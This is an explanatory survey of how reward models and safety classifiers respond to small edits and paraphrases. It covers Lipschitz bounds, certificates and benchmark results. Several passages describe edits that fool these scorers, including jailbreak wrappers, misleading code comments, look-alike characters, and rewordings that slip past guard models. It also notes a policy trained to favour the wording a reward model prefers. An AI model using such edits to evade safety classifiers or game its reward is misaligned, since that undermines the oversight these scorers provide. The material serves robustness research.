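# How smooth reward models and safety classifiers are over small token edits

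## What smoothness means for a model that scores text

Reward models and safety classifiers are neural networks that take in a text and return a number. A reward model estimates how good an answer is, and developers use it to train language models and to choose between candidate answers. A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the surrounding software blocks or reports the text when the number is too high. Both kinds of model can give very different numbers to two texts that differ by a few words and mean the same thing. Research on their smoothness studies how much such small edits can change the number, and whether it is possible to prove a limit on that change.

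These networks read text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In current models, that vocabulary often has around a hundred thousand entries. A token edit substitutes, inserts or deletes one token. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a single extra space can change how the software splits the surrounding string. One keystroke may therefore amount to several token edits.

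### The models that do the scoring

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a "scalar head", a layer with a single output. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, describe two ways to train it. If people have given each answer a grade, training minimizes the squared difference between the grade and the model's score. If people have only picked the better of two answers, training maximizes

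log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the winning answer, y_l the losing one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of preference. A gap of 0 between two scores stands for an even chance that a person would prefer either answer, and a gap of 2 for a chance of about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss where it was, so a reward of 7 means nothing until one knows what rival answers get. A process reward model is a variant that scores each step of a chain of reasoning.

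A safety classifier, or guard model, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it when the score exceeds a threshold τ. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open-weights classifier, describes guards as a layer outside the assistant that inspects a request before the assistant answers, so that the system can allow, block, log or escalate it. The score can come from an ordinary language model. For example, ShieldGemma, a baseline guard in *PAM* (2025), derives it from the probability of the token "Yes". Lowering τ catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. In live products, false alarms affect real users, which is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates on production traffic. That paper's production system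 runs a simple linear classifier first and a combination of classifiers second, so its final decision depends on more than one score.

Language-model judges also score text, but without a special output layer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a model a question and two answers and prompts it to write a short critique, then choose A or B. Wu and colleagues get a number from such a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the tokens A and B. From here on, "scorer" means any of these models.

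### From slopes to edits

For functions of ordinary numbers, the standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) defines it as the largest value of the ratio ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of different inputs u and v. It is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. When f is differentiable and its inputs fill a convex region, the constant equals the largest gradient norm (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). This measure suits images because one can brighten a pixel by a thousandth and see how the output changes.

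A token cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. According to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), the methods for images do not carry over to text because text is discrete and its length varies. A network first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and one can take gradients with respect to those vectors, but the points around an embedding correspond to no token. A gradient there describes inputs that nobody can type, and the nearest real token may lie well outside the region where the gradient is informative.

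The discrete replacement starts from a choice of distance between texts. For a text x and a budget of d edits, define

ω(x, d) = the largest value of |f(x') − f(x)| over all texts x' with dist(x, x') ≤ d.

This is the most that d edits can do to the score of x. The Lipschitz form makes a claim about all texts at once: K is a valid constant if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ K · dist(x, x')

for every pair x and x'. It follows that ω(x, d) is at most K·d. When dist counts edits, the smallest valid K has a simple reading. It is the largest jump that a single edit causes anywhere, because a chain of d single edits joins any two texts at distance d, and the total change cannot exceed d times the largest jump in the chain. The argument needs every string along the way to count as a text, however garbled.

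Any model that scores text between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of K = 1, even if it behaves erratically, because two different texts are at least one edit apart and their scores differ by at most 1. This constant isn't useful because it allows a single edit to move the score from 0 to 1. K is useful only if it is much smaller than the usual distance between a score and the threshold.

Exhaustive search can't find ω(x, d) either. A 100-token text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about ten million neighbours that differ in exactly one token and about fifty trillion that differ in exactly two.

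### Which distance

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so it covers only substitutions. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. Luo and colleagues recommend edit distance as a foundation for Lipschitz analysis of language models because it is a metric, meaning that it is never negative, is zero only for identical texts, is the same in both directions, and is never more than the sum of the two texts' distances to any third text.

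The choice between Hamming distance and edit distance determines what a guarantee covers. Adding one word to the front of a fifty-word message gives an edit distance of 1. The Hamming distance is undefined because the lengths differ, and trimming the last word to restore the length still leaves almost every position changed. A guarantee about substitutions therefore doesn't cover adding a word. For texts of equal length, the edit distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, so a guarantee over all texts within d edits includes the corresponding Hamming guarantee and is harder to meet. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves guarantees of this wider type, and in its formula the bound for a budget of r edits is weakest when all r are substitutions. The unit of distance also matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count characters while Chen and colleagues count tokens, so a radius of 2 covers different changes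 in each case.

Neither distance tracks changes in meaning. One prompt in reWordBench, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", is seven word edits from its paraphrase, "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that test for excessive refusals, contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", which is two word edits away but should get the opposite verdict.

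Some researchers therefore drop the edit count and use a paraphrase set, which contains every rewording of x that a competent reader would judge the same way as x. Smoothness then means that the score stays nearly constant across the set, which is much closer to what one wants from a scorer. Nobody can list the whole set, so in practice another language model writes a sample of paraphrases, and the largest score change in the sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The sample can also include rewordings that don't belong in the set. Wu and colleagues concede that their more natural transformations may not preserve meaning perfectly.

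### Average change, worst change and flips

People who call a scorer "robust" may mean that random edits change its score little on average, that no edit up to some size changes its score much, or that edits don't change its decisions. A scorer can be robust in any one of these senses without being robust in all three.

If the same 100-token text scores 0, and only one of its possible single-token substitutions changes the score, raising it to 1, then the average change is one ten-millionth. The worst change, ω(x, 1), is 1, the full range of the score. A tester who samples a thousand random edits will almost certainly report a perfectly stable model, though a careful search may find the exception.

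An average also depends on which edits are treated as likely. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, start with functions on binary strings, where the sensitivity at a string is the number of positions at which a single flip changes the output. The extreme case is parity, which reports whether the count of one symbol is even or odd. Every flip changes it, so a string of length n has sensitivity n. For natural language, they replace the count with the variance of the output over substitutions that are plausible in context according to a language model. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the sampled replacements for "gorgeous" are all favourable because the neighbouring adjectives are, so the predicted sentiment does not change. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "bleak" fits as well as "funny", and the variance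 is about 0.6. The measure deliberately gives little weight to improbable strings, which makes sense for predicting how hard a task is to learn. It would be a poor guide to security, because an attacker can use strings that ordinary writers never produce.

A flip is a change in the decision that people draw from the score. A safety classifier flips when an edit moves a text's score across the threshold τ, and a reward model flips when an edit reverses the order of two answers. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the size of the change and the flip separately. It defines the margin m as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. After a meaning-preserving rewrite of the preferred answer alone, the margin becomes m', and the method records both |m − m'| and whether m' is below zero. The flip indicator depends only on m', so it also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly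 before the rewrite. Wu and colleagues instead transform both answers and check whether their order stays the same, because an edit such as wrapping an answer in quotation marks may deserve a slightly lower score but should not change the order when both answers receive it. They show a leading reward model reversing its preference after a change of a few words.

The invented numbers below illustrate how weakly the size of a score change is connected to whether the decision flips. The first two rows give reward scores for an edited answer compared with an unedited rival, and the last two give safety classifier scores with τ = 0.5.

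| Case | Score to beat | Before edit | After edit | Change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | no |
| Answer B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| Request C | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 | no |
| Request D | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 | yes |

Which column matters depends on how the score is used. Software that picks the better of two answers is unaffected by the large drop in answer A. But reinforcement learning trains a language model against the raw score, so the three-point difference in reward for wording will push the model towards whatever wording scores higher.

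A Lipschitz constant links the two columns. If each edit can move the score by at most K, then edits totaling less than the score's margin above the threshold divided by K can't flip the decision. Luo and colleagues prove this for vector inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the version for text, in which the number of safe edits is the margin divided by K, rounded down. With K = 0.1 per edit, request C has a margin of 0.48 and withstands any four edits. Request D has a margin of 0.02, so the formula doesn't guarantee that it withstands even one. A small K therefore protects confident decisions but gives little protection to close ones. For a pair of answers, the relevant margin is the gap between their scores, and if someone can edit both answers, edits to either one use it up.

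### Why a good scorer must sometimes jump

A model that scores text should not be perfectly smooth, because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning. "This drug is safe during pregnancy" and "This drug is not safe during pregnancy" differ by one word, and a reward model that grades medical answers must give them very different scores. If the right scores differ by 4 points, no correct reward model can have a K below 4. The score should be invariant to edits that preserve meaning and sensitive to edits that change it, even though both kinds of edit can be equally small.

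In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use images to distinguish two kinds of failure. A model fails by sensitivity when a small change alters its output but not the true label, and by invariance when a small change alters the true label, as people see it, but not its output. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, shifting the pixels by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 could not change its correct answer. Within that limit, they tried to turn digits into other digits. When an algorithm made the changes, human judges read 37% of the altered images as a different digit, and the classifier agreed with the judges on 60% of all the altered images. When people made the changes, those figures were 88% and 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed a constant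 answer even for some changes that should have altered the answer.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, one from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family. Rephrasing or padding a solution changed the score by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples, an excellent result if smoothness is the only criterion. The researchers then paired solutions with the wrong questions. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly barely changed. When they corrupted the reasoning itself, Qwen's score fell sharply for some solutions but stayed high for many others. Stable scores under rewording are therefore weak evidence of a reward model's quality unless the model has also been tested on edits that should change the score.

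Several benchmarks test for this. One of them, *RM-Bench* (2024), targets two weaknesses, which *RightDiff* (2026) describes as insensitivity to subtle differences in content and susceptibility to style. When style favored the worse answer, even leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% on RM-Bench, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tests with planted errors may still overstate how well a scorer performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, during its development, wrong answers were hardest to reject when the errors had arisen naturally, and easier when a language model had been told to insert subtle errors.

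When a safety classifier is smooth in the wrong place, the usual cause is vocabulary. If its score stays high whenever the word "kill" appears, the classifier will block a programmer asking how to kill a process as well as someone asking how to kill a person. XSTest checks for this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. HaloGuard 1.0 applies the idea to training by generating, for every harmful subcategory, harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming words and change only the intent.

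### Attacks from above, certificates from below

A certificate is a proof that a scorer's decision stays the same, or that its score changes by no more than a stated amount, for every input in a stated set. Chen and colleagues consider the lowest score that a harmful text can reach within distance d. If that score is at or above τ, the detector is certified at that text to distance d. The certified radius is the largest d for which this can be proved. The condition only limits how low the score can fall, because an edit that makes a harmful text look more harmful doesn't help it escape detection.

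For any text, the model's decision withstands every combination of edits up to some number, but in general nobody can compute that number. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and certificates give a lower bound. For example, if someone finds six edits that get a harmful request past a classifier, the number is at most five, and if a proof covers every combination of two edits, it is at least two. Over a whole test set, the share of texts that no attack has broken is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and the share with a certificate is a lower bound.

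A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. Chen and colleagues ran a strong search, with full knowledge of the system, against several defences that use no randomness, and measured robustness fell to nearly 0% for most of them. Against defences that randomly alter the input before scoring it, the same search left robustness above 60%, even though it could append 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means. They attribute the high figure to randomness hindering the search, and expect the true robustness to be far lower. Randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many randomly altered copies of the input, is attractive partly because it also allows a proof of a lower bound on robustness.

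Certificates err in the opposite direction. A proof has to cover every allowed edit, and it usually does so by overestimating how much the output can change. For example, multiplying the worst cases of a network's layers gives a valid bound that Luo and colleagues describe as quick to compute but typically loose. A model with a certified radius of 2 could therefore have a true radius of 2 or 20. Estimating the Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients often comes closer to the real value, but it doesn't prove a bound, because the sample can miss the worst point.

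A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of edits that changes a classifier's decision, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if they cover the same kinds of edits. For example, an attack that defeats a classifier by inserting six words does not contradict a certificate that covers ten substitutions.

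## How reward models respond to rewording and small edits

RewardBench, a popular test set for reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, and the best models of late 2024 passed about 95% of items. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by rewriting these items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They then counted how many items the same models still passed.

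### The 28 rewrites

Nine "controlled" rewrites apply a fixed template. They put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, add spaces around punctuation, append a random web link, a Twitter handle or a string of tautologies, quote the better answer next to the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter. Ten "naturalistic" rewrites imitate noise from ordinary use: paraphrases by a language model, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, speech synthesis followed by speech recognition, look-alike characters from other alphabets, five kinds of typo, and the deletion of one random word. The last nine target particular subjects. They alter Python code, swap the format of mathematical answers, or surround a request with jailbreak text meant to stop an assistant from refusing.

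Wu and colleagues ran all of this on ten models from the top of the December 2024 RewardBench leaderboard. Seven have a scalar head, and three are language models that choose between answers A and B. The published version also tests GPT-4o. The main result for each model is the change in its ranking accuracy, the share of items on which it ranks the better answer higher. Wu and colleagues use this measure rather than raw scores because any flaw a rewrite adds usually appears in both answers.

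Ranking accuracy can hide a lack of smoothness because preference flips in opposite directions cancel out. If a rewrite turns 10% of items from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18% of the preferences have flipped. The rise or fall in accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the share of preferences that flipped. One of the ten models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, started from a low accuracy of 71% and gained 12.9 points when both the prompt and the answers ended in meaningless tautologies. This gain is a bad result for smoothness, because the added text reversed the model's preference on at least 12.9% of items.

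### Small edits and large ones

The table below groups some of the rewrites by size, which varies greatly. It shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, as an average over the ten models and as a range from the worst-affected model to the least affected.

| Rewrite | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Light edits** | | |
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each answer | −1.9 | −4.4 to +0.7 |
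| Spaces around punctuation | −1.3 | −2.3 to −0.6 |
| Random web link appended | +0.4 | −2.2 to +5.4 |
| **Edits throughout the text** | | |
| One wrong letter in 30% of words | −6.3 | −19.0 to +4.4 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in 50% of words | −6.8 | −17.2 to +4.8 |
| Paraphrase | −12.1 | −15.6 to −7.9 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | −14.0 | −20.7 to −5.2 |
| Look-alike characters | −30.4 | −39.0 to −19.8 |
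| **Large changes to the prompt** | | |
| Jailbreak text (four templates) | −12.0 | −82.4 to +15.3 |
| Better answer quoted before the prompt | −17.2 | −42.8 to −2.7 |
| Prompt encoded in a 13-letter shift | −22.3 | −64.3 to −4.7 |
| **Edits to answers in one subject** | | |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | −10.5 | −22.6 to +0.9 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | −1.9 | −19.5 to +22.0 |
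| "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse | −59.2 | −86.0 to −34.8 |

The light edits barely change the rankings. No model lost more than 4.4 points when a random word was deleted from each text, even though some of those deletions must have removed an important word.

Typos seem to do more damage, but the average loss of 6.3 points is the effect of dozens of edits at once. With one wrong letter in 30% of words, a 100-word answer contains about thirty errors, and the number of token edits is even higher because a misspelt word often breaks into several tokens. The losses also vary widely between models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model lost 19 points and its 8-billion-parameter one lost 5, so a larger model isn't necessarily more stable.

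Replacing letters with look-alike characters, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е", can change nearly every token of a text without changing how it looks to a reader. This edit reduced the accuracy of all ten models to between 51% and 63%, not far above guessing. GPT-4o lost only about 9 points.

Paraphrasing cost every model at least 7.9 points, which is a more practical concern than odd characters because people reword things all the time. These losses are harder to interpret, however, because some of the rewrites changed the meaning. Speech recognition turned the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and repeated translation turned the instruction "Name two animal species" into "It names two animal species". Wu and colleagues required such texts to stay close to the original according to a sentence-similarity model, but some damaged ones evidently passed. For the paraphrases,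 they gave a strict instruction to keep the meaning and did a small manual check. Some of the 12 to 14 points therefore comes from flawed rewrites, and nobody has measured how much.

Results from jailbreak texts and ciphers are weak evidence about smoothness, because these changes add whole paragraphs or make the prompt unreadable. With ciphers, one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92% to 28%, well below the chance level expected of a model that can't decode the prompt. A likely explanation is that it judged the answers by how they looked, and that the worse answers in RewardBench often look better. The effect of jailbreak texts varied widely between models. Under one template, a 70-billion-parameter judge fell from 91% to 8%, while an 8-billion-parameter judge gained 4.5 points.

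A small formatting change can lower a reward model's accuracy on mathematics. In RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 59%. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, was unaffected. The two models that lost accuracy had apparently treated the box as a sign of correctness, so part of their original accuracy came from the formatting of the test set.

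The code edits show most clearly why it matters whether both answers change in the same way. When the comment "# bad" follows every line of both programs, the models lose 1.9 points on average. When the worse program gets "# good" instead and the better one keeps "# bad", they lose 59.2. The amount of added text is almost identical, and the programs still run the same. The comments' effects on the two scores largely cancel out when the comments match, but add up when they differ. A small change in scores might be reasonable, since such comments could be read as a reviewer's verdict, but that hardly justifies preferring the broken program in most cases.

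### Score changes that rankings hide

An appendix to reWordBench reports the raw scores of the better and worse answers before and after each rewrite, for the seven models with a scalar head. These scores are the closest the benchmark comes to measuring ω(x, d), the largest score change that d edits can cause. Wu and colleagues found that even some rewrites that barely changed the accuracy shifted the scores substantially, so they regard the accuracy figures as a lower bound on the harm. Swapping the answer formats lowered the scores of correct solutions and raised those of incorrect ones.

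To compare models with different scales, they converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. This shrinks changes at the ends of the scale. A fall from 6 to 3 becomes a fall from 0.998 to 0.953, whereas a fall from 1.5 to −1.5 becomes one from 0.82 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning often uses the original score, in which both are falls of 3 points.

A shift that both answers share can also do harm when developers compare scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) demonstrated this in *Poolwise* with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness. They selected the highest-scoring 30% of all the answers, as a developer might when choosing training data. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction shifts the scores of all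 four answers to a prompt equally, so it can't change their ranking. But it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. These shifts didn't come from rewording, but if a reworded prompt raised the scores of all its answers equally, it could change a selection in the same way, and a ranking test such as reWordBench would record no change.

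### Process reward models and the wrong kind of flatness

*Reward Under Attack* measures score changes on single solutions, without comparing them to a rival answer. Its test set, PRM-BiasBench, is built from step-by-step mathematical solutions in ProcessBench, which GPT-4o rewrote in eight ways. Four types of rewrite keep the reasoning intact, and the other four break it or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets, for one Qwen and one Skywork process reward model.

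| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
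| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The first four rows show what one wants from a smooth scorer, but the lower four show that the score doesn't reliably fall when the reasoning goes wrong. With Skywork, an unfounded assumption lowers a solution's score by 0.15 points on average, about two or three times the usual variation from harmless rewording. Both models lower the score less for a solution to an entirely different problem than for one whose numbers don't match the question. A 2025 workshop version of *Reward Under Attack* reports that a substantial fraction of corrupted solutions kept high or unchanged scores. The researchers suspect that the models mostly detect whether a text reads like good reasoning. That would explain why neither rewording nor planted errors change the score much, since both leave that impression intact.

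Part of Skywork's result has a more charitable explanation. Skywork's model estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, and the researchers use its score at the last step. Qwen's model is meant to identify the first error, and they use its lowest step score. In their published example, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20. If later steps never use that assumption, the final answer is still right. The flaw should therefore lower Qwen's score but might reasonably leave Skywork's unchanged.

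The plots and the table in *Reward Under Attack* conflict on unrelated questions. The plots show a typical fall of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but the table's averages show a larger fall for Qwen. Skywork's average change in the table is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which model is better at detecting a wrong question.

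The checking procedure may also make the rewording results look slightly too good. GPT-4o first confirmed that each harmless rewrite kept the reasoning. The researchers then inspected by hand only the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5, and removed any with a flaw. Excluding bad paraphrases is sensible, but this inspection could remove only large score changes.

The flatness also depends on whose text the reward model is scoring. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to earn high scores from a smaller Skywork process reward model, then had its solutions rephrased. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, although the mathematics was the same. Training had steered the language model towards wording that the reward model favoured, and the reward model was much more sensitive to style on such text.

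### Testing for a loss of confidence

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for losses of confidence that occur before a preference flips. For each pair of answers, they compute the model's confidence in the better one, σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. They then perturb the pair or its prompt, recompute the confidence, and subtract the new value from the old. If confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the ranking stays the same, but the test still includes the difference of 0.35.

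The test itself rests on a simple idea. If a perturbation has no systematic effect, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one of the same size. One can then flip the signs of the differences at random without changing what the data look like. The method does this B times and counts how often, c, the flipped data show an average fall at least as large, relative to its standard error, as the real data. The p-value is

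p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

With 999 rounds of flipping and 4 such cases, p is 0.005. The method also computes an effect size, the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A model fails if p is below a chosen significance level and the effect size is above a user-set tolerance. Many tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so a correction limits their expected share among the failures.

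Zang and colleagues applied ten perturbations to 26 reward models. Five change the prompt with quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random link, or typos. The other five change the answers through synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, or translation combined with the other changes of style. They report that 21 models fail on everyday chat. Their detailed results show a significant fall in confidence on at least one perturbation for 22 models, and on both prompt and answer perturbations for 15.

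Changes to the answers did more harm than changes to the prompt. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms lowered the confidence of 20. Random links affected 13, spaces around punctuation only 3, and quotation marks only 2. Two newer models, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series released in 2025, lost significant confidence under both synonyms and translation, and the one built on Llama also did so under usernames, links and typos. Confidence held up well in mathematics and code but much worse in chat and safety.

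To test whether measured risk matters for training, the researchers chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. A language-model judge then compared the two. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the version trained on perturbed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is encouraging for the method, but ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

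The test has two weaknesses as a measure of smoothness. First, it detects only falls in average confidence, so it misses a perturbation that raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half. It also misses a general rise. Markdown formatting, for example, increased the confidence of the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model with an effect size of 0.49, which is larger than most of the falls that count as failures. Second, the effect size divides the average change by the standard deviation, so it doesn't show how large the change is in absolute terms. An average fall of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an effect size of 0.5, whereas a fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives only 0.2.

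### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree that extra spaces and quotation marks have little effect, but they disagree about other edits, sometimes for the same model. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model was the most sensitive to misspelling of the ten tested in Wu and colleagues' reWordBench, yet Zang and colleagues list it among the four models with no significant failures. This is probably because Zang and colleagues put typos only into the prompt, while Wu and colleagues put them into the prompt and both answers. Different errors in the two answers can lower their scores by different amounts, and an answer of several hundred words contains far more errors than a short question.

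The two studies disagree in the opposite direction about random links. In reWordBench, an 8-billion-parameter model from the GRM family lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when links followed the prompt and both answers. In the other study, a link after the prompt lowered the same model's confidence by 0.26 standard deviations, a highly significant drop. The test items differ, but the results are consistent if the link narrows many score gaps without reversing them.

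Process reward models seem far steadier than ordinary ones, with scores that change by less than 0.1, while paraphrasing lowers the accuracy of others by 12 points. But differences between the tests may exaggerate the gap. The process reward models were tested only on mathematics, where Zang and colleagues found ordinary reward models stable too, and where Wu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing. Process reward models' scores also lie between 0 and 1, which compresses changes near the top. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is a fall of 1.65 in the unbounded score before the logistic function is applied. And testing solutions one at a time can't show whether an edit would reverse the ranking of two solutions with similar scores.

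The type of model also matters in some tests but not others. In reWordBench, language-model judges and models with a scalar head were similarly fragile under paraphrasing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a clear difference between types when it tested models that score how well a robot's recorded behaviour fulfils a written goal, rewording only the goal. When the wording shifted between describing the action and describing the result, general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Two models trained specifically to give rewards were substantially more stable. Greater size alone was not enough to make a general-purpose model stable.

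Judges that generate their scores as text can give the same text different scores on repeated runs, so some of the variation across rewordings may not come from the wording. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects by dividing the variance of the score across rewordings by its variance across exact repeats. Only a ratio above 1 indicates that rewording adds variation. The scalar-head models don't need this correction because they give essentially the same score each time.

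### What a sample of edits can establish

All of these tests sample edits, so the largest change they find is only a lower bound on ω(x, d). Suppose a tester makes 1,000 random single-token substitutions in a 100-token answer and none flips the preference. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such substitutions would flip it. Out of ten million possible substitutions, up to about 30,000 could still do so.

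Benchmarks usually test few rewordings of any one text. reWordBench generates one paraphrase per item, which gives a fair estimate of how often a random paraphrase of a random item makes a model fail. It can't distinguish a model that fails on every paraphrase of a few items from one that fails on a few paraphrases of every item. Someone who can try many wordings would find one that makes the second model fail on any item.

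Searching for harmful paraphrases gives a stronger lower bound. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses gradients to guide up to 15 rounds of rewriting against recent models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It starts only from pairs the model ranks correctly, so flips in opposite directions can't cancel out. Its reversal rates measure what a persistent adversary can achieve and aren't comparable with the averages in reWordBench, whose rewrites were not fitted to any model. Wu and colleagues expect rewrites fitted to a particular model to cause larger drops than theirs.

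## How safety classifiers respond to rewording and added text

A safety classifier affects users through its decisions, so researchers usually test one by counting how often a change of wording reverses the verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example with two harmless refusals. Its scores run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), the reverse of the usual direction, with a threshold of 0.5. A guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so it passed the first and flagged the second.

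### Paraphrase tests on six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos measured how common such flips are in six open guard models, a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset built for research on hate speech, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer them. The same model then paraphrased each answer several times and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. Each guard scored the original answers and the paraphrases that passed. (The same sets can also train a guard to score all versions alike, which Pinneri and Louizos did with a target that allows for skewed scores.)

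The table shows the label flip rate, which is the share of originals with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label. It divides the originals into three groups by their own score.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
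| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Label flips in the two outer groups are more serious than flips in the middle group, because a confidently unsafe text's score has to rise by at least 0.25 to change its label, while an ambiguous text's score may already be close to the threshold.

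The 50% flip rate for the larger Llama Guard probably comes from only 18 texts. Pinneri and Louizos don't state the group sizes, but readers can infer them from other percentages in the appendix. For example, 59.09% of the originals that this model scored below 0.5 flipped, which is 13 out of 22. The smallest whole numbers that fit all the figures are 9 flips among 18 confidently unsafe originals, 10 among 12 ambiguous ones, and 5 among about 2,030 confidently safe ones. A measured rate of 50% on 18 texts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 74%. The other guards' unsafe groups look small too (53.12% matches 17 out of 32), so the table can't show which guard is most stable on unsafe text.

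Pinneri and Louizos also average the three rates, which gives 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard. This average gives 12 ambiguous texts as much weight as 2,030 safe ones. Overall, about 24 of the 2,060 originals flipped, or 1.2%, but this figure is also misleading because almost all the originals are easy, harmless answers.

The counting rule also raises the rates. A set counts as flipped when any of its paraphrases flips. If each paraphrase had an independent 7% chance of flipping, about half of all sets of ten would count as flipped. This rule makes sense if the concern is a persistent user who needs only one wording to get through. But it overstates the effect of a single random rewording, and one bad paraphrase can cause a whole set to count as flipped.

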